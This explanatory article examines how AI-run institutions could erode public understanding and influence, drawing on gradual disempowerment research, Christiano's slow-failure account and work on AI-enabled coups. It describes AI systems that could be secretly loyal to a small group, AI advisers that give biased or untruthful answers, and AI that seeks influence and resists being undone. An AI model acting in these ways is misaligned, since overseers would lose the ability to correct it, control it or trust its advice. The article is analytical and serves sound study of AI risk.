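# Losing understanding of and influence over AI-run institutions: power concentration, dependence and lock-in

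## What it means to lose understanding of, and influence over, governing systems

Work in AI governance and political philosophy considers how people could lose understanding of, and influence over, their institutions if AI systems did most of the administration, economic planning, legal work and advising that people do now. These institutions may run well by the usual measures, with payments arriving on time, courts clearing their backlogs and the economy growing. Most of the people living under them could still be unable to explain how their government works or do much to influence it. No country has reached that point. To forecast whether any will, writers draw on economic and political models, analogies with older institutions such as civil services, and observations of how people behave with today's automated systems.

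### Two separate losses

Understanding a governing system means knowing what it does, why it does it, and how to find out. People mostly rely on the last of these. Few city residents could say what is added to their water or who decided how much, but they know that a utility supplies it, an inspector tests it, and a reporter could ask for the results. Influence is the ability to make the system act differently, whether by voting, bargaining, refusing, appealing or leaving.

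Everyday life supplies cases of each without the other.

| | Has influence | Has no influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands** | A member of a small housing co-operative who reads the accounts and votes on the rent | A pupil who knows the school's phone ban and the reason for it, and has no say in it |
| **Does not understand** | A patient who cannot follow how a drug works but can refuse to take it | A customer whose bank closes his account after an automated check, gives no reason and hears no appeal |

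The patient has some power even though she does not understand the drug. She can refuse it because the law requires the doctor to ask her first, and she can refuse sensibly because a pharmacist, a drug regulator and a second doctor understand the drug on her behalf. The pupil has understanding but no power. Transparency alone would not prevent this, because a government could publish every rule its AI systems follow and still give nobody any say over them.

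Losing understanding and losing influence each make the other more likely. A patient who does not know there is a drug in the drip cannot refuse it. People without influence have trouble getting explanations, because officials tend to explain themselves to those who can impose consequences on them.

### An invented example: the benefits agency

Suppose a national benefits agency has replaced its 1,000 caseworkers with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agents decide 10,000 claims a day, faster than the caseworkers did and with fewer errors. To check a claim, they exchange messages with AI agents at the tax office, the banks and the larger employers. A director and a few reviewers remain. The example does not assume that any AI system is hostile or malfunctioning.

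| | With 1,000 caseworkers | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimants** | Rarely know the rules, but can phone the person who has the file, bring in a missing payslip, complain or appeal | Get a prompt decision and a readable letter; can appeal, though no person has the file |
| **Caseworkers** | Know the rules, the local employers and the usual mistakes; can use discretion, warn a manager, talk to a newspaper or strike | Have left |
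| **Director and reviewers** | Can pull any file and ask its author for the reason | See speed, cost, error rates and a sample of cases; can rewrite the agents' instructions but cannot foresee all the effects |
| **Legislature** | Can summon officials and change the law | Can still change the law, but relies on the agents to estimate what a change would do |
| **Courts** | Can hear the caseworker as a witness | Can read logs from several institutions, with no witness who took the decision |

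Formally, very little has changed: the same statute sets the payments, claimants have the same right of appeal, and the next election is on the same date. Most claimants are better off. If the agents get one claim in a hundred wrong, they make 100 errors a day, which affects many households but is still a lower error rate than the caseworkers had.

The agency's annual report would not show what it gave up. A thousand people used to know how the benefits system worked, and any of them could resist an instruction. Caseworkers also made policy in small ways every day. Schneier on Security's *AI Has a Democracy Problem* argues that, in government generally, implementation at street level "creates, shapes and modifies policy as often as it executes it". Caseworkers could use this discretion to bend a rule for a widow or against a family they disliked, and ending that kind of discretion is among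 the better arguments for the agents.

### Dependence and opacity

Claimants, the director and the legislature are now all in a state of *epistemic dependence*, which means they rely on another person or system for a belief or decision that they cannot check for themselves. The condition is much older than AI, and the philosopher John Hardwig named it in a 1985 article. Claimants depended on caseworkers too, but a claimant who doubted her caseworker could ask a different one, and the director could ask any of them.

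Those questions get harder to ask when the system is *opaque*, meaning that the people it affects, or those who oversee it, cannot follow its reasons for a decision. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that people often conflate. The first is secrecy. The firm that built the agents may guard their design as a trade secret, or the agency may hide its fraud checks so that cheats cannot work around them. The second is lack of technical training. Even if the agency published everything, most citizens would be unable to read it. The third is the scale and nature of machine learning. A trained model consists of a great many numerical weights adjusted to fit data, and the reason for a given output is not written anywhere in it. Burrell examined a spam filter and a small neural network that reads handwritten digits, and found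 that even in these modest programs the inner workings did not match the way a person would explain the same judgment.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A disclosure law can address secrecy, and schooling or a hired expert can address a lack of training, but these remedies do little about a model that its own builders cannot fully explain.

Burrell was writing about single systems. At the benefits agency, the interaction of many systems adds a fourth source of opacity. Suppose a cleaner with two employers stops receiving her housing payment in March. An agent at one employer had entered her February wages a week late, so the tax office's agent counted two pay packets in one month. Her bank's agent had tagged a loan repayment from her sister as income. The benefits agent added up the figures and stopped the payment. Each agent followed its own institution's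 rules and left a record. An auditor who completely understood any one of these agents would still need to compare all four institutions' records to explain why the cleaner lost her money, and privacy law may well forbid that. Nobody wrote the rule that the agents jointly applied to her, and an update to any one of them can change it.

### Contestability, leverage and lock-in

The cleaner has a right of appeal, but she may lack *contestability*, the practical ability to challenge a decision and get the institution to reconsider it and, if it is wrong, change it. She would have to find out which record was wrong, persuade the body that keeps it to correct it, and hope that the correction reaches the benefits agent before the next payment date. If an AI adviser could do all that for her in an afternoon, she might have more contestability than she ever had with a caseworker. The example doesn't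 give enough detail to tell whether she has more or less than before.

*Leverage* is a different kind of influence. People have it when an institution needs something only they can give, such as work, taxes or obedience. A strike by the 1,000 caseworkers would have stopped payments within days, and ministers knew it. Claimants had little leverage of their own even then, but they could vote, and they had some protection because caseworkers could refuse to carry out a cruel instruction. When AI agents replace the caseworkers, claimants keep their votes but lose that protection.

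*Lock-in* means that a state of affairs has become very difficult or impossible to reverse. In its first year with the agents, the agency could rehire its old staff. After fifteen years, those people have retired, nobody has trained successors, and the tax office and the banks have rebuilt their own procedures around the agents. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They consider the loss permanent once people have no realistic way to regain control, and accept that this could happen while humanity survives and even prospers. Their analysis is conceptual, and they do not estimate the probability of that outcome.

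### Older forms of the problem

Most of these ideas predate computers. In the 1910s, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that the power of officials rests on knowledge, which comes partly from professional training and partly from the files they work with. They protect their knowledge of the files by declaring it secret. A minister dealing with them is like an amateur facing experts. Weber's remedy was a parliament that could use its influence over officials to understand their work, through committees with the power to summon them and make them show what they knew. He was gloomier about lock-in. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he counted a fully developed bureaucracy among the hardest social structures to destroy, because the people under it depend on it and have nothing to replace it with.

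AI agents in the benefits agency hold the same position as Weber's officials, but his remedy depends on the officials being citizens with careers, salaries and reputations, whom a committee could put under oath.

In the 1920s, two American writers disagreed about whether citizens could understand public affairs. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people act on simplified pictures of a world that is too large and changes too quickly for them to know at first hand. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he concluded that nobody can be competent in all the matters on which citizens of a democracy are asked for an opinion, and that the most the public can do is step in at moments of crisis to back the people in charge or turn them out. The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but rejected the conclusion in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He wrote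 that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it, and that a class of experts cut off from the public will no longer know the needs it is supposed to serve. He wanted better public discussion and better reporting of what experts find out. Dewey had reviewed both of Lippmann's books in *The New Republic* before writing his own, but Lippmann did not publicly answer him, and it was largely later writers who presented their disagreement as a debate.

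Lippmann thought people could keep a crude influence without much understanding. Dewey doubted that such influence would be worth much, because people who had never worked out together what their problems were would not know what to use it for.

The same disagreement appears in current writing on AI and democracy. Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* discusses a 1950 Isaac Asimov story in which four great computers steer the world economy through peace and plenty. Their apparent mistakes turn out to be deliberate moves against people plotting to undermine them. Sorota argues that citizens are half ready for such an arrangement because representative government already runs on a "paradigm of deference", in which voters state a preference every few years and leave the daily decisions to others. Lippmann would have agreed with this description of representative government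 but found less to regret in it.

*AI and Democratic Publics* takes Dewey's side and criticizes the growing scholarship on whether machine learning could improve, or even replace, the institutions that aggregate citizens' opinions. It argues that this scholarship rests on strong and often unstated assumptions about how democracy works. A related objection, published on Schneier on Security, is that people form their preferences in the course of governing. If so, a system that measured everybody's wishes perfectly and acted on them would still leave out part of what democracy is for. Because this argument is about the nature of democracy, measuring how well an AI-run agency performs could not confirm or refute it.

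### How experts rank the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent survey of expert opinion, though it addresses a somewhat different question. It is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several anonymous rounds and members see each other's ratings and reasons before revising their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The panel considered 24 AI risks. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, members divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they add pragmatic, cost-effective ones. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance,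 more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Separately, all members could pick the three risks that worried them most.

One of the 24 risks is "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covers the delegation of key decisions to AI and AI decisions that diminish human control. As a result, people may end up "less able to shape a fulfilling life, or cognitively enfeebled", according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in this risk.

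The panel gave the highest expected severity to dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. Loss of agency was not in that group, nor was it among the experts' five most common worries, the fifth of which was chosen by 21.6% of them. With pragmatic safeguards, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks and exceeded 10% for only five, not including loss of agency, so the average for loss of agency was between 5% and 10%.

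Power centralization, a closely related risk, scored far worse. Its severity rating was 3.47 out of 5, the fourth highest of the 24. The estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 was 18% without added safeguards (95% interval about 12% to 25%) and 11% with them. It was also the second most common concern, at 23.5%.

This result does not show that losing influence over institutions is a second-rank problem. The category mixes different kinds of harm. One panel member justified a rating by citing suicides among people who rely on chatbots for emotional support, which has little to do with how a benefits agency works. The subject is also spread across several of the 24 headings, including overreliance, lack of transparency, power centralization and governance failure, so an expert worried about all of it had to split the vote. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their severity scale may suit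 security threats better than gradual social change, and five years is a short time for a slow process to do damage. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth in severity, and the researchers think this gap may partly reflect concerns the scale does not capture.

Other features of the study push the numbers up. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The researchers describe the percentages as a summary of belief and don't claim that events will occur at those rates.

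In the written comments, one member put loss of agency in the top three because they thought most people would neglect it. They named the interaction of AI agents as the likely cause. Millions of agents would produce patterns that nobody intended, and people would depend on the system too heavily to switch it off and examine it. This is one person's conjecture, and it extends the cleaner's case to a whole society and adds lock-in. The panel as a whole rated users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the risks, and gave developers and governments the main responsibility for dealing with them. Another member wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

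### Five views of the prospect

Writers who have considered where this leads hold roughly five positions.

- People keep influence only while institutions need their work, taxes and obedience, so the step-by-step replacement of people by AI would drain that influence away without any seizure of power, a process known as gradual disempowerment.
- AI could let a small group take control on purpose, because it could stand in for the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation rulers have always needed.
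- Rule by systems that people cannot understand is wrong even when it works well, a charge that the philosopher John Danaher has pressed against what he calls algocracy, or government by algorithm.
- Such dependence is ordinary, much like everyone's reliance on doctors, engineers and civil servants, and societies can manage it with the methods they already use for experts.
- AI can give people more understanding and influence than they have now, by explaining the rules that apply to them and helping them to argue their case.

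## The view that people keep influence only while institutions need them

Caseworkers at the benefits agency could refuse a cruel instruction, which protected claimants even though nobody had designed it to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies rest on protections of this kind, and that AI could remove them one after another without anyone seizing power. The paper argues from economic statistics, political history and analogy, and gives no probability for this outcome. Six researchers wrote it, including the computer scientists David Krueger and David Duvenaud. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

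### The argument in six claims

AI researchers usually call a system aligned when it does what its designers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions as well. In their sense an economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, and they leave aside whether the result is just. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly produce what people want today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
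2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy (explicit control). Institutions also have to serve people to some extent because they run on human labour and thought (implicit alignment).
3. If institutions came to rely less on human labour and thought, both explicit control and implicit alignment would weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems would pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
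5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a drift away from human interests in one would make the others worse.
6. If all of them drifted together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Implicit alignment is the effect of leverage that people may not know they have. In the paper's example, farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas supply a cup of coffee, mostly out of self-interest, because customers can pay for it. Customers can pay mainly because they do useful work themselves. This works even if nobody plans it or cares about coffee drinkers.

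Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. These figures show how heavily the economy depends on people now, but not how it would work without them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing and arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated work. AI could compete with people across nearly all thinking work, which would leave them no new kind of work to move into. The paper concedes that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to appreciate "because we have never seen its absence".

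They also include a simple model adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In it, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task. That result depends on the assumption that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero within a fixed time. If the assumption is roughly right, good wages in the early years of AI would not be evidence against the argument.

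People may also give up their place in the economy before AI can fill it. If students and employers expect machines to do all translation, they have little reason to invest in training new translators. They will invest their money elsewhere, partly in AI, and the resulting shortage of translators will make the machines more necessary.

### How a state could stop needing its citizens

Most governments depend heavily on their citizens for tax revenue, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them productive. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make states more inclusive. If AI systems did most of the work and inventing, much of the revenue would come from AI profits instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those of oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing their people much.

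Armies and police forces restrain governments in two ways. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, the soldiers may stage a coup or stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse orders. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints. AI surveillance would weaken a third restraint, the threat of mass protest, because a government that can predict unrest can stop it before it creates any pressure.

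The change is less noticeable in law. Today people write, interpret and enforce the law, using discretion at every stage. AI systems already draft contracts and analyze legal documents, and they might later draft statutes and decide cases. Laws that only machines need to read can become far more complicated than laws that a clerk has to apply. Citizens would then need an AI system to find out what their rights are.

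This could happen even if no government wants it. Rivalry between states gives each one a reason to automate its defence and economic planning before the others do. AI systems would appeal to administrators because they can analyze data around the clock, put a new regulation into effect almost at once, and in the long run cost less than officials. They would appeal to rulers because, if they work as intended, they take no bribes, build no rival power base and never refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Citizens would benefit from the absence of bribery, but there would no longer be officials who could protect the claimants by refusing an order.

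Citizens could first experience *relative disempowerment*, staying comfortable while their share of influence shrinks. Crime and petty corruption fall, tax revenue grows and public services improve. Elections continue, but the winners ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. An oversight board may still meet, but it can examine the systems' decisions only with the help of more AI. Protest achieves less because the state no longer needs the protesters' cooperation, and a government loses less by cutting back civil liberties.

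*Absolute disempowerment* is the worse case, in which people can no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms. The paper describes both conditions for each of the three systems it examines.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People live well on capital income, redistribution or a basic income, while a growing share of activity serves AI operations | AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop supplying some necessities |
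| **Culture** | People have more art and entertainment than ever, most of it AI-made, and little say in how culture develops | Ideologies that harm people can spread without needing human followers to survive |
| **State** | Services improve and elections continue, but voters and even politicians have little effect on the main decisions | The state serves its own survival, treats people as a risk to manage, and applies laws they cannot comprehend |

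Relative disempowerment in culture is compared to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists now produce more elaborate work and reach wider audiences than before, within states where their cultures have little influence. Absolute disempowerment in the economy is compared to the situation of cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". These analogies show how different the two conditions are, but they are not evidence that disempowerment will happen. Growth figures would be a poor guide to absolute disempowerment and would miss relative disempowerment entirely, because a country could do well on all the usual economic measures while its people lost their say in it.

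### How the economy, culture and the state could weaken each other's checks

These systems can correct one another, as when a state regulates a market or public opinion restrains a state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same channels can carry harmful influence just as well. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both government policy and popular attitudes to smoking. The wealth of an economy that had stopped serving people could influence policy and attitudes in the same way.

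Attempts to solve the problem in one part of society can also create it in another. Suppose that AI has taken most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but the state gains leverage over citizens because they depend on it for their living and it no longer depends on them for revenue. Similarly, if the state protects people from manipulative AI-made media, it gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct control of the state also has a drawback, since whatever is distorting the culture would affect policy faster.

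Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, and a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them. This put a rough limit on how destructive a belief could be. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could remove that limit. An early example in the paper is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes adopted a volatile, defensive persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, will now adopt a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. According to the paper, the harm so far has been small. One persona is weak evidence for a claim about culture as a whole, but it does show a cultural pattern spreading partly because machines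 reproduce it easily.

All of this could happen, on their account, while every AI system does what its own user or operator asks. The cleaner, for example, lost her housing payment while each agent followed its institution's rules. Competition produces the same result on a larger scale. A company's AI may serve its shareholders faithfully and still recommend replacing the staff, because rival companies are replacing theirs. Duvenaud told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that a personal AI perfectly aligned with its owner does not stop a race to the bottom among owners. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "Phase 2" problem in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. After a society has aligned AI and prevented catastrophic misuse, which is Phase 1, it still has to keep people in charge. He adds that "gradual" may mean only a few years.

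### Two related accounts

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow failure instead of the stereotypical malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. In the first half of his account, machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure", which leads to a slow-rolling catastrophe. For example, if the director of the benefits agency told the agents to reduce complaints, they could do it by making good decisions or by making complaints harder to file, and the monthly figures might look the same. In the second half, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

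Christiano adds this mechanism of measurement, which explains how people could keep setting goals for their institutions and seeing them met, yet get less and less of what they wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* needs something like it to support the claim that AI would make existing bad incentives worse. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out that the mechanism requires machine learning to favour easily measured goals much more strongly than people and their institutions already do. Its writer was not convinced that the outcome is likely enough to worry about, but did not call the objections decisive. Christiano was also describing what happens if researchers fail to make AI do what its users intend, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose influence even if researchers succeed.

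Christiano later said, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, that he expects a world in which "there are very few humans who understand the most important domains". On the podcast AXRP (2021) he compared AI systems, with some reluctance, to employees who together have become far more powerful than their employers. In his comparison, the employers eventually cannot undo the arrangement, because by then almost everyone doing anything in the world is an AI system that does not want it undone.

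*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on the motives of those who already have power. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their ordinary citizens worse than countries with more varied economies do. Drago and Laine argue that companies and governments that earned their money from AI would have little reason to invest in people, because they would get little return from it. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago also discusses "pyramid replacement", in which a firm automates its most junior jobs first and then works its way up.

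In this version, owners and officials stay in charge and become stronger and more secure, while everybody else loses the bargaining position that work gave them. *The Intelligence Curse* therefore proposes averting AI catastrophes with safety technology that does not require central control, spreading AI tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and bringing institutions closer to ordinary people. Kulveit and his co-authors instead suggest human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own, but they expect such limits to be stopgaps. The more profit a rule forbids, the more companies gain by getting around it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others.

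### Why people would let it happen

It is hard to see why people would give up their influence if AI systems obey them and give them good advice. The AI governance researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, examines the paper's three systems and finds this question unanswered in each. He thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either require AI that fails its users or end with a few people holding power.

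In the economy, he accepts that human wages would disappear. Income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people, and capable AI could invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, anyone could add more of them by building computers, so competition would push their pay down towards the cost of running them. Governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50%. In culture, AI might produce nearly everything, but people with money would still choose what to consume. People who chose badly would visibly suffer, and others would copy those doing well.

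Davidson is most sceptical of this view when it is applied to the state. He counts a few leading countries and a few leading AI companies, controlled by perhaps dozens of people. Each of them could ask a truthful AI whether the present course would cost them their power. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and AI could help them negotiate. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but all humans are disempowered is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He calls his notes very rough, after a couple of days' work, so the figure is best read as a sign of his doubt.

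Wiblin raised the economic objection with Duvenaud as well: if people own all the AI systems, their income need not fall. The paper already addresses this with a historical case from the researcher Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with far more wealth than entrepreneurs but still lost power to them. In online discussion, its authors have added that ownership protects people only as far as the state enforces it. Someone who loses her savings but can work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might. They also noted that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Critics answered that such rules would also keep AI systems from investing, so the gains would go to the people legally allowed to invest. The critics have the stronger argument if the question is whether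 *all* people lose economic power, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who owns no shares.

Proponents of this view also doubt that formal authority guarantees real power. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much they collect or how it is spent. Other participants objected that English kings did not lose power without noticing. Charles I fought a war against Parliament's forces and was executed, and later kings gave up power with his example in mind. That history fits a violent takeover at least as well as a gradual one, and in any case the power went to other people.

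The disagreement about competition is more fundamental. One of the paper's authors describes a simple model with two teams of people and AI systems, both initially run by the people. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same order on condition that its people are sure to remain in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. He predicts that Team A will win, but that its people will no longer be running it. A critic asked why both teams could not survive, and thought it harmless for Team A's people to hand over every decision as long as they got to spend the profits. The model shows what happens when any loss of speed is fatal. How close real competition comes to that is an empirical question, and Davidson complains that the paper never works out how strong the pressure would be towards any specific activity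 that harms people, such as ceasing to grow food.

Advice may also fail simply because people do not want it. An AI system that respects its user's wishes will also respect the wish not to hear that a profitable plan will end badly. Some problems can be solved only if nearly everyone listens. If half the governments in an arms race let their AI advisers negotiate a treaty and the other half think the idea is foolish, the race goes on. Davidson's side has a partial answer, though it protects only presidents and shareholders. Even those who care only about personal power already have a selfish reason to refuse an arrangement that would take it away, and they can refuse without a treaty.

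The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. The authors mean AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything outrageous. They think gradual disempowerment could happen with such AI, but agree that it would not happen if AI wisely carried out the considered values of humanity as a whole. They also ask to whom a government's AI would be aligned. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions they did not make. If it served the president personally, a republic would be turning into a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials in the first case would not see this coming and change the AI's goals.

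Davidson also built the strongest case he could for the other side, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting AI models for particular customers. Many customers prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers, so companies sell them one. People who object tend to use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. New ideologies emerge to justify what everyone is already doing. Truthful AI remains on sale, but most people do not buy it. The AI in this story never seeks power, but it does not fully serve its users' real interests. The story therefore supports both the paper's argument about competition and Davidson's view that some misalignment is needed.

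### The claim that carries the most weight

The argument depends most on the claim that people's control weakens when institutions stop relying on their labour and thought. For implicit alignment this is close to true by definition, since an agency without caseworkers has none who could refuse an order. For explicit control it is a prediction, because votes, court orders and share ownership might still work in a country where hardly anyone had a job. If they did, people could use them to correct the drift that the other claims describe.

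This is also the least supported of the six relative to how much depends on it. No state has ever run without its people's work, so the evidence comes from oil states and the history of how citizens won the vote. In both cases, governments still needed human soldiers and officials. The claim that people would end up unable even to keep themselves alive is more speculative still, but the view does not depend on it. Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence in this way, but disputes that the people at the top would lose theirs.

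## The view that AI lets a small group take control

Davidson doubts that everyone would lose influence together and thinks it far more likely that a few people would end up with nearly all of it. This is *power concentration*, in which a very small number of people make the important decisions for everyone else. Much of the thinking about it comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the transition to very capable AI might go. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could help someone seize a state. Hadshar (2025) also covers slower routes to power concentration in *Extreme power concentration*, written for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on which problems to work on. Nobody has taken over a country with an AI workforce, so both works draw on how rulers have kept power in the past and consider what AI might change.

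### Why rulers have needed other people

Large undertakings need many people. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and that Amazon takes about 1.5 million to run. Their leaders have to convince the staff that the work is good, or at least tolerable.

Governing also requires other people's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders and a broad workforce to keep the economy going. The philosopher David Hume wrote in the 1740s that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. He added that a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his own soldiers like men, through what they believed.

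This check is weaker against coups, which may need only a small number of active people. A few battalions have sometimes taken a country because the other forces agreed not to intervene. But a coup still needs many more people to stand aside, and whoever wins then depends on the daily work of officials, police and tax collectors. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

Suppose the minister responsible for the benefits agency wants to stop payments in districts that voted against the government. If the agency relies on 1,000 caseworkers, many of them would have to carry out the order, and one call to a newspaper might end it. If it uses AI agents instead, the director and perhaps one engineer could carry out the order in an afternoon by changing the agents' instructions. The agents might still refuse if their developer had trained them to put the law above the minister's orders.

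AI could also make the ruler's own supporters unnecessary. Generals and party bosses can usually bargain with the leader they put in office because he still needs them. Davidson and colleagues think a ruler with capable AI could replace these people too, after which strikes and civil disobedience might have little effect and nobody inside the regime could hold him to account. People would lose the same leverage as in gradual disempowerment, but here somebody would deliberately exploit the loss.

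### Loyalty and access

Davidson and colleagues name three features of advanced AI that would make coups easier, even in established democracies. They are considering systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber offence.

An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. Armed forces would probably be cautious about weapons that act without soldiers, but competition with a rival country could lead them to adopt such weapons sooner. A powerful head of state could also press for systems that put his commands ahead of the law. Loyal AI could increase surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents even if only the civil service used it.

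An AI system could also be secretly loyal to a small group, advancing its interests while appearing to serve the law and the public. Unlike a human spy, a developer can copy such a system into an entire workforce. Davidson and colleagues think the greatest danger comes from leaders of AI projects, especially where AI systems have already replaced the employees who might have noticed it. Outsiders would have trouble finding the loyalty if the people hiding it also had much better AI than everyone else.

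The remaining danger is that a few senior people in a company or government could have exclusive access to AI systems far better than anyone else's. Their opponents would then have no comparable systems to counter them with.

Unequal access already exists, in a mild form. In April 2026 about 50 companies had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #166*, the White House was deploying the model widely for its own use while in effect vetoing Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 120 companies. There are good security reasons to restrict a very capable model. Criminals can use the same capabilities that help firms find weaknesses in their own software, and a standard argument against releasing everything is that AI might put biological weapons within reach of more people. But Mowshowitz reports that part of the White House's motive was a worry that the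 government might not get enough use of the model itself.

This is one commentator's account of one episode. It shows that a company and a government could jointly decide who used one of the strongest models, and that a restriction may serve more than one purpose. But it doesn't indicate that anyone gained political power from the arrangement, and 50 companies is many more than a handful of people.

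### Power grabs and economic forces

Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile describes three dynamics that could concentrate power: power grabs, economic forces and what she calls epistemic interference. The experts she consulted disagree about which matters most. She worries mainly about combinations of them, because wealth buys political influence, control of an institution makes it easier to gather wealth, and people who cannot see what is happening cannot object to either.

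A power grab means taking control of an existing institution, as in a coup. Even a successful one would leave the group far from controlling the future, because no institution today, including the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions about it.

A small group could gain control legally, through economic growth. If AI systems became able to do AI research, each generation could help build a better one, and progress might speed up dramatically, in what is known as an intelligence explosion. The company or country where this happened first might hold a monopoly on the best AI for a time and earn trillions of dollars a year. If it kept growing faster than the rest of the world, it would eventually own almost everything. A company that started with 1% of the world's wealth and doubled its fortune relative to everyone else's each year would own more than 99% in the fourteenth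 year. Hadshar calls this kind of reasoning naive and thinks many complications make the outcome less likely. For example, a government could tax or break up the company long before then. But if the economy were changing that fast, elections every few years might be too infrequent to have much effect, and a state that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have a reason to put those companies' interests first.

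It is very uncertain how soon any of this could begin. In a survey that Hadshar cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human *tasks* by 2047, but when asked about all human *occupations*, they gave the same chance by 2116. The answers differ by nearly 70 years even though the questions sound similar, which is a reason not to rely on either date.

### Epistemic interference

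Almost everyone, including most people who are powerful now, has an interest in stopping a small group from taking control. Davidson relied on this when he argued that presidents and company heads could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose their position. This safeguard can fail under severe *epistemic interference*, which is the erosion, deliberate or not, of most people's ability to see what is happening and coordinate in their own interest. The president's AI may then give an untruthful answer, and the president would have no way to tell.

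Hadshar suggests four causes:

- **Secrecy.** People who are gathering power have a reason to hide it. Even those who are not may find it hard to describe what their AI can do without giving away sensitive information.
- **Speed.** Events could move too fast for any person to follow, so that only those with the best AI and the most computing power could make sense of them in time.
- **Biased advice.** AI advisers may subtly favour the companies that built them.
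- **Persuasion.** A group with superior AI could lobby each member of a legislature individually, with arguments, money and help for the next campaign fitted to that person.

Some of this can happen without bad intent. A company might deliberately train its AI adviser to favour the company, but the same bias could arise if nobody considered how the training would skew the advice.

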